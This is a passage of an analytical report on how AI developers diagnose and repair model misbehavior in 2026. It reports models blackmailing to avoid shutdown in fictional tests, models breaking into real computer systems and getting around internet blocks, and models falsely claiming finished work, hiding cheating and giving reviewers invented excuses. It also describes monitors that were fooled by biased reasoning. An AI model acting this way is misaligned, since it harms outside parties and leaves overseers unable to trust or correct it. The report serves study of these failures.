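Redwood does not consider these errors typical of Anthropic's safety work, because Anthropic's risk assessments did not rely heavily on readable reasoning. It also praises Anthropic for disclosing the errors and OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. Yet readable reasoning is declining at both companies. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain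 of thought less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Written reasoning may therefore not stay informative even if reward never influences it.

### Why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail

Anthropic's best-documented root-cause repair began with a fault in the Claude 4 models. In tests with fictional scenarios, the company gave a model a goal and access to a firm's email, then let it discover that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The models sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

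Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three possible causes:

1. Training meant to make the model helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behavior.
2. The model had picked it up from training in other skills, such as programming.
3. Safety training had never covered situations of this kind, so the model fell back on what it had learned from its pretraining text, which includes many stories about dangerous AI.

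They concluded that the third was mostly responsible. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 had consisted of conversations, but in the tests the model was an agent with tools. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 was also more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues took this as a sign that safety training had improved the character called Claude more than it had changed the model's expectations of AI in general.

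Their first remedy was to train on scenarios structured like the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of these, in which an AI with a strong goal gets an unethical opportunity to pursue it. They then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the AI declined. The table gives the misconduct rate averaged over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

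| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI declines | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Training on thousands of correct decisions in nearly identical situations made only a modest difference. Adding explanations of the decisions helped much more. The researchers got these explanations by telling Claude to think carefully about ethics while it wrote the examples, then deleted that instruction before training on them.

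The advice data in the last row gives the most useful result, because it hardly resembles the test. Typically, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and Claude talks through the choice. The AI has no tools, and nobody threatens to shut anything down. The advice data worked as well as the largest set of test-like scenarios, with about 1/28 as much data.

The quality of the advice was essential. In the last step of data preparation, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave) and rewrote the answer to fit. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely better than with no added training.

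Training on test-like scenarios also did not improve results on a separate automated audit, which covered many other kinds of misconduct. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test can be worse than useless, because the misconduct remains and the developer loses a way to detect it.

Anthropic had already released two models trained on such scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations very different from the test it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models did. Anthropic switched to the broader methods for Opus 4.5, after learning that its earlier fix was only a patch. Breunig inferred a similar pattern from the changes in Claude's system prompts.

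A second set of experiments tried to change how the model expects an AI to behave. The researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on invented stories in which AI characters behave well, none of which were about blackmail. In a model that had received little other training, this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Documents taught the constitution better than the same information in question-and-answer form. The researchers think this is because models usually learn facts from documents, whereas training a model on answers it has no basis for may also teach it to make things up.

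The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) support the idea with a related method in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained each model on documents about a written specification of how it should behave, then gave all the models the same alignment training. Models with different specifications ended up with different values.

In a third, even simpler change, Kutasov and colleagues added more varied system prompts and tool descriptions to existing safety conversations, although the model never needed the tools. Results on the blackmail and sabotage tests then improved noticeably faster during training.

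All three methods change the training data and help with cases that the data doesn't cover, so they count as root-cause repairs if the diagnosis is right. The evidence for the diagnosis is weaker than the evidence for the remedies. Training on good advice could reduce blackmail whatever had caused it. The researchers ruled out the first two causes partly because reinforcement learning did not undo the improvement. But that experiment used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so it is weak evidence about whether training in programming or other skills had contributed.

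Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating. Their experiments mostly used smaller models, and the zero rate of blackmail they report for Opus 4.5 covers only the situations Anthropic tests.

Seven months later, Lindsey gave the less hopeful general assessment that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that work on Claude's character may change its behavior in only a few contexts. The two views are compatible, because *Teaching Claude Why* also documents two failures to generalize, first from conversations to agents and then from test-like scenarios to the wider audit. Finding data that did generalize took many attempts, and the success was limited to one family of faults.

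Lindsey also explains why Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, changed its priorities in 2026. The team used to work mainly toward a complete account of how neural networks operate, but now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including investigations of why models misbehave. Lindsey attributes part of this shift to model misconduct that had affected real people and systems. Public failures can evidently lead a company to put more resources into finding causes, though Lindsey also cites the decline in readable reasoning.

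### The security-test incidents of 2026

The failures that contributed most to this demand happened in tests. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises, all built by one outside partner. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is normal in such tests.

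In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had decided that it should not have taken those statements at face value. It now also named two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

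An experiment with Claude Mythos 5 supports the new explanation. Researchers restarted the model partway through its incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized in its incident that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. It became much less likely to attack when researchers added signs that it lacked permission.

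Anthropic had described milder versions of both faults in earlier system cards, before it disclosed the incidents. One card described Claude Fable 5 rationalizing price-fixing in a simulated business, although the model had called the practice unethical. Another described Mythos Preview searching for users' credentials. But the earliest incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6, took place in January 2026, before either card was published.

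The changes Anthropic announced fall into three groups.

| Kind | Changes |
|---|---|
| Containment | Stronger isolation for high-risk security tests; no internet access by default and a check of the set-up before every test; explicit limits in each prompt; confirmation that each task has a legitimate solution |
| Monitoring | A classifier that blocks attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person; wider review of how staff use AI agents; new tests before release based on the incidents |
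| Training | A pause of several weeks for higher-risk environments, some of which stayed closed for review; further work to fix or remove environments that reward misconduct; more alignment training |

Anthropic applied the containment rules to its own tests and asked outside partners to adopt them. The rules address the immediate cause, since the company believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated. They repair the faulty test environment, but they are a patch for a model that acts recklessly, because they leave its dispositions unchanged.

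Monitoring has a similar limit, and a monitor that depends on honest reasoning can also fail when the reasoning is biased. Anthropic's new blocking classifier reliably caught this kind of behavior in the company's tests. But a separate monitor that reads chains of thought after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it too treated the model's claims to be in a simulation as true.

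Training is the hardest part to assess because Anthropic could not find a single root cause of the biased reasoning. Examples appeared in its training records but did not become more common during training, so the environments probably did not reward biased reasoning directly. Adding alignment training reduced it on a test the company had kept separate. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

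That is a substantial improvement, though 30% is still high. The figure may understate or overstate the danger, because the newer models acted only after stating that they were in a simulation, and this time they were right. Anthropic had a treatment that helped but did not know exactly why, which is common for developers and a reason to keep the containment and monitoring in place. It was plainly not keeping quiet about a known repair to save money.

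Anthropic had also put a lot of work into security before the incidents. In April 2026 it began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. That pause counts against the idea that Anthropic was cutting corners to ship products. But Anthropic acknowledges that the work overlooked tests, above all those run by outsiders. The exercises that failed put other people's systems at risk, while the security work was mainly meant to protect Anthropic's own systems, including its models and customers' data, which it had strong commercial reasons to defend.

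For its investigation, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other incident as serious. It has promised to publish such findings regularly, and its *Alignment* page lists a report from October 9, 2026 on unintended actions in tests and internal use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently. It has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information, so it should be able to check Anthropic's account of the causes against evidence the company didn't select.

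## Staff accounts, outside users and the cost of delays

Outside investigators like METR are one check on what companies report about themselves. Heavy users run into faults that no incident report covers, and departing staff can describe priorities that a company wouldn't publish. Each group has only partial information, so it helps to compare their accounts with what companies do even when it sets them back.

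### Overselling work that is hard to check

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for large research and programming projects, often leaving them to work alone for long periods. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which Redwood published in April 2026, he reported that the models stopped early and said they had finished, played down flaws in their work and, on very hard tasks, often cheated without making it clear.

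In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that the program could switch to other work while waiting. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because nothing they tested had changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old code for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had really done the conversion, the model said no.

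In another case, several agents worked in parallel on raising a score, and one got ahead by blatantly cheating. The model that merged their work didn't point this out, so Greenblatt wasted time on the combined version. When he asked about cheating, the model identified it immediately.

Greenblatt mainly blames how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in reinforcement learning. If a grader can't easily tell whether a long piece of work is complete, a model can score higher by skipping the parts where a failure would be obvious and describing the rest confidently. He also suspects that training rewarded stopping early, perhaps through a length penalty or because the model failed any task that exceeded its text limit. If developers used a length penalty, which is a common quick fix for padding, it may have helped teach models to leave work unfinished. Greenblatt can't see Anthropic's training,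 so this is a guess.

Greenblatt's attempts to correct the behavior as a user show how one patch can lead to the next. He first told the model to be thorough and to resist its tendency to stop early, but it often ignored these instructions. A checklist helped somewhat, and a second AI that reviewed the work helped more, but the model gave the reviewer excuses, such as time limits that didn't exist. He then blocked the model from stopping until it said it had completed the checklist, and sometimes it said so falsely. The model also treated any hint of hurry or a budget limit as a reason to stop, so he had to remove such hints from his instructions and set budgets higher than he wanted.

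A mix of prompts and reviewers, tailored to each problem, reduced one aspect of the misbehavior by about 80% and a related one by about 50%. It also made the work slower and more bloated, and with Opus 4.6 the most thorough checklist did more harm than good. Reviewers seemed to judge a project less accurately when the agents had already used similar reviews to guide their work. Wong and colleagues found a comparable weakness in detectors used during training.

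Other customers with this problem would have to build something similar, which is the kind of duplicated effort that Tsoy's analysis suggested.

All of this is one expert's experience, with informal percentages and no controlled comparison. Greenblatt acknowledges that his usage is unusual because he gives models tasks near the limit of their abilities. He expects far fewer problems in ordinary programming under close supervision. In many of his examples, he couldn't be sure whether the model was misaligned or just not capable enough. Both models are now several releases old.

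### What commercial pressure is likely to fix

Greenblatt expects companies to fix much of this. He gave about a 70% chance that the behavior would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. Both forecasts apply to work that is as difficult for future models as his was for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Companies have strong reasons to act, because unfinished work annoys customers and slows the companies' own research.

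But he thinks similar faults are very likely to persist in tasks where experts often disagree and a quick check by a person isn't enough. Much safety research involves such tasks, including judging whether a plan for controlling a more capable AI would work.

How a company fixes the visible faults therefore matters. It could collect better labels for programming and research tasks it cares about most, or pick goals that are easy to measure and train hard on those. Either would improve the grading where customers and engineers notice failures, but could leave the model no better at assessing a safety argument. Making models careful in general would help with both the visible faults and safety arguments, but Greenblatt thinks commercial incentives don't strongly favor models that can do very confusing conceptual work on their own.

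Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory gives the same prediction, with customers' complaints as the measure and hard-to-check work as the neglected task. But faults would also persist on hard-to-check tasks if companies were trying to fix them and nobody knew how to build a reliable grader, so their persistence alone doesn't show that incentives are the cause. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing how much effort companies have put into the problem.

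### Leike's case that alignment looks solvable

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that Anthropic had focused its research on overseeing such tasks for "a good chunk of 2025" without making much progress. The team's best guess was that the tasks it had labels for didn't benefit from extra reasoning, so its techniques had little to improve. At Anthropic, the lack of a working method therefore seems a better explanation than a lack of trying, although Leike doesn't say how much the company spent.

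His essay is otherwise optimistic. Early in 2025, he wrote an internal memo because he was worried about cheating and deception in models trained heavily with reinforcement learning, but by the end of the year he thought the memo had aged badly. In Anthropic's automated audit, one AI tries to draw another into misconduct and a third judges the result. Scores improved from the Claude 4 models in May to Sonnet 4.5 in September, and again with Opus 4.5 in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

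Leike thinks the most important lesson is that simple interventions are very effective. His main example is that Anthropic used some extra training data to reduce blackmail and similar misconduct by agents to almost nothing from Sonnet 4.5 onward. That example is weaker than it looked in January, because Kutasov and colleagues have since shown that Sonnet 4.5's fix was only a patch.

Leike's other example is closer to a root-cause repair. Anthropic found that one dataset was making Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognize when it was being tested. It removed the dataset, and the finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. Deleting data takes little work once someone has identified the data responsible.

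Readers objected that this kind of training only teaches a model what not to say and leaves it otherwise unchanged. Leike replied that a newly pretrained model is neither aligned nor misaligned, so the question is how it becomes misaligned afterward. He wrote that researchers who deliberately created misaligned models had to try hard to do so, and that more RLHF then removed the misalignment. He also cited evidence beyond the audit, including fixed tests, tools for examining a model's internal workings and daily use by millions of people.

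The claim that more RLHF removed the misalignment is difficult to verify, because a model that has stopped showing a fault may still have it, as in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues. It also does not always take much to make a model misaligned. Qi and colleagues did so using Anthropic's own production environments, though they chose ones with known loopholes. Their result also supports Leike in one way, since a company can close loopholes that reviewers can find.

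Other insiders share his view that current models are improving. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal memo, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger judged most current models to be pretty well aligned.

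Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic relies too much on its own metrics and on its staff's experience with the models. Employees who mostly give a model ordinary programming tasks would see little of what he saw. He also raises the possibility that commercial incentives lead a company to understate faults. Some of the disagreement is about which tasks to judge the models on.

Both sides treat the outcome as open. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Greenblatt as writing that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try" and Leike as saying that a problem can be solvable without having been solved yet. If they are right, companies' incentives to keep trying after the visible faults are gone matter a great deal.

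### Is OpenAI's culture to blame?

Another explanation is that some companies are careless in a way that others are not. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, which a writer called Fiora posted on the forum LessWrong in July 2026, makes this argument from three failures:

1. GPT-4o learned to flatter users from their own ratings.
2. OpenAI's o3 model often reasoned in strange, barely readable language. Fiora suspected that OpenAI had punished the model for revealing its cheating in its reasoning.
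3. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a security test.

Fiora thought the common cause was that OpenAI habitually patched its models, adding training tasks and pressure until their surface behavior looked right and ignoring what they were learning underneath. Anthropic, by contrast, tried to give its models good values before the most intense training.

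Fiora later added a note asking readers to discount everything after the three examples and the diagnosis, because a prediction that Claude was better in this respect had proved wrong. Fiora was probably referring to Anthropic's disclosure at the end of July that its own models had broken into outside systems.

One commenter argued that the o3 example didn't belong on the list. OpenAI had said in 2024, before it released o3, that it avoided training directly on the chain of thought. A later comparison found o3's reasoning more useful for monitoring than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, although Claude's was much easier to read. A researcher who had seen o3's reasoning at several stages of training thought that supervised fine-tuning was the most likely cause of the odd language. Redwood's account of accidental training on the chain of thought also counts against the example, since the errors it lists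 were Anthropic's.

Another commenter noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was cheating heavily at about the same time as o3. The commenter also recalled tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI often cheated on security tasks, OpenAI's perhaps one and a half to two times as often. The commenter's best guess was that reinforcement learning currently outweighs differences in how companies shape a model's character.

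A third commenter pointed out that OpenAI has more users and gets more press attention than its rivals, so outsiders notice more of its failures. The commenter said that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick flattered users more than any released version of GPT-4o, but that few people used it.

The similar faults at Anthropic suggest shared causes, such as competitive pressure or a training method that nobody knows how to make safe. A careless culture at one company would instead explain a large gap between it and the others.

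### Two resignations

Former employees have made broader complaints. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported the resignation and a response from Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Speaking personally, Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. He therefore agrees with Coxon about the size of the danger, but his assessment doesn't settle whether Anthropic is acting responsibly.

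By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

As reported, neither the complaints nor OpenAI's reply was about training fixes. Coxon's and Robinson's departures suggest that some well-placed people think safety gets too little priority, but a company could neglect safety in many ways and still repair its training data carefully. The employees who told The New York Times how return visits affected the choice of a GPT-4o update gave much more specific evidence.

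### What companies gave up by waiting

OpenAI's claim that it slows down when necessary is easier to check. In the decision model, the value lost to delay, D, is often the largest cost of a repair, so accepting a delay is some evidence of how much a company is willing to give up for one. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in the second half of 2026.

| Delay | Length | Reason given | Main use of the time |
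|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models due for release | Two weeks, by August 18 | Hugging Face attack; a new model's hacking ability | Isolating and monitoring models |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18 | The same | Smaller runs to study behavior and test safeguards |
| OpenAI's training of its most advanced models | 11 days, to October 1 | Agents exceeded their instructions | Blocking internet access and tightening security |
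| Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | A higher standard, with no incident behind it | Protecting the model from theft; alignment |

The direct costs were modest for companies of this size. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts' estimates that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack cost between $4 million and $15 million. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second.

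Lost time could cost more. If all of that $1 billion in growth depended on new models, and the pause delayed them all by two weeks, OpenAI would lose about $150 million a quarter. The true figure is probably lower, because Sam Altman said the pause would affect later releases but not the next one. Still, OpenAI slowed down while investors were complaining that it was growing more slowly than Anthropic.

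刘 quotes some online commenters who were skeptical. Outsiders can't easily tell a pause for safety from a pause because training is going badly, and a developer gets better publicity by citing safety.

Most of the changes OpenAI described in August were safeguards. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company separated risky programs from the internet and from each other, and kept many jobs paused until they could move to the more secure system. It also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the work.

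The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. OpenAI would pay for a repair once, but it pays for monitoring as long as the models run, so it has a financial reason to want models that need less of it. But it can't safely reduce the monitoring until it trusts the repair, so for a while it has to pay for both.

In the same post, OpenAI described some work on causes. It said it was improving its reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behavior across more tasks, and training models to be more honest about what they have done. It also said it was reducing behavior that exploits weak graders, which could mean either strengthening the graders or penalizing the exploits. It gave no figures for this work, so outsiders cannot compare the effort with what it spent on security.

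In September, experimental models got around OpenAI's block on internet access through a flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI paused training again. When it resumed, it barred internet access during training of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Like Anthropic's containment rules, this does not reduce the models' tendency to look for a way out.

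During the second pause, OpenAI gave up a finished model, a bigger loss than in the first. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, The Wall Street Journal) reported that the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due for release in October and was better than its predecessors at completing long tasks and at writing. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

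OpenAI could have released the model with an instruction to ask first and report honestly. It chose not to, which makes this the clearest case here of a company refusing to rely on a patch. The decision also fits Greenblatt's prediction, because both faults showed up in tests and would have hurt paying customers. The second fault resembles the one that led OpenAI to pause internal access to a long-running model earlier in the year, so the training it added then either did not carry over to GPT-6.1 Astra or was not enough.

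In August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, but in November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in pretraining. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

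The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. A six-week delay can have such a small effect partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during it. If that research loses little time, the delay also sets Anthropic back by less than six weeks, which makes it weaker evidence of what the company would sacrifice.

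The estimate covers how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, but not how Anthropic uses the time. Amodei named two purposes, better protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and better alignment, but didn't say how the effort would be divided. Protecting the weights helps prevent theft but doesn't change how the model behaves. The alignment work could include unusually deep repairs, such as changes to the pretraining text, which a company can make only before pretraining starts. Kutasov and colleagues traced the blackmail mainly to pretraining text.

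Anthropic's other steps are similarly mixed. It has paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, which is a safeguard. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed out that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If Repenning and Sterman are right that prevention fails mostly for lack of staff time, that transfer could do more for root-cause repairs than the six-week pretraining pause, provided the researchers don't spend their time on urgent patches.
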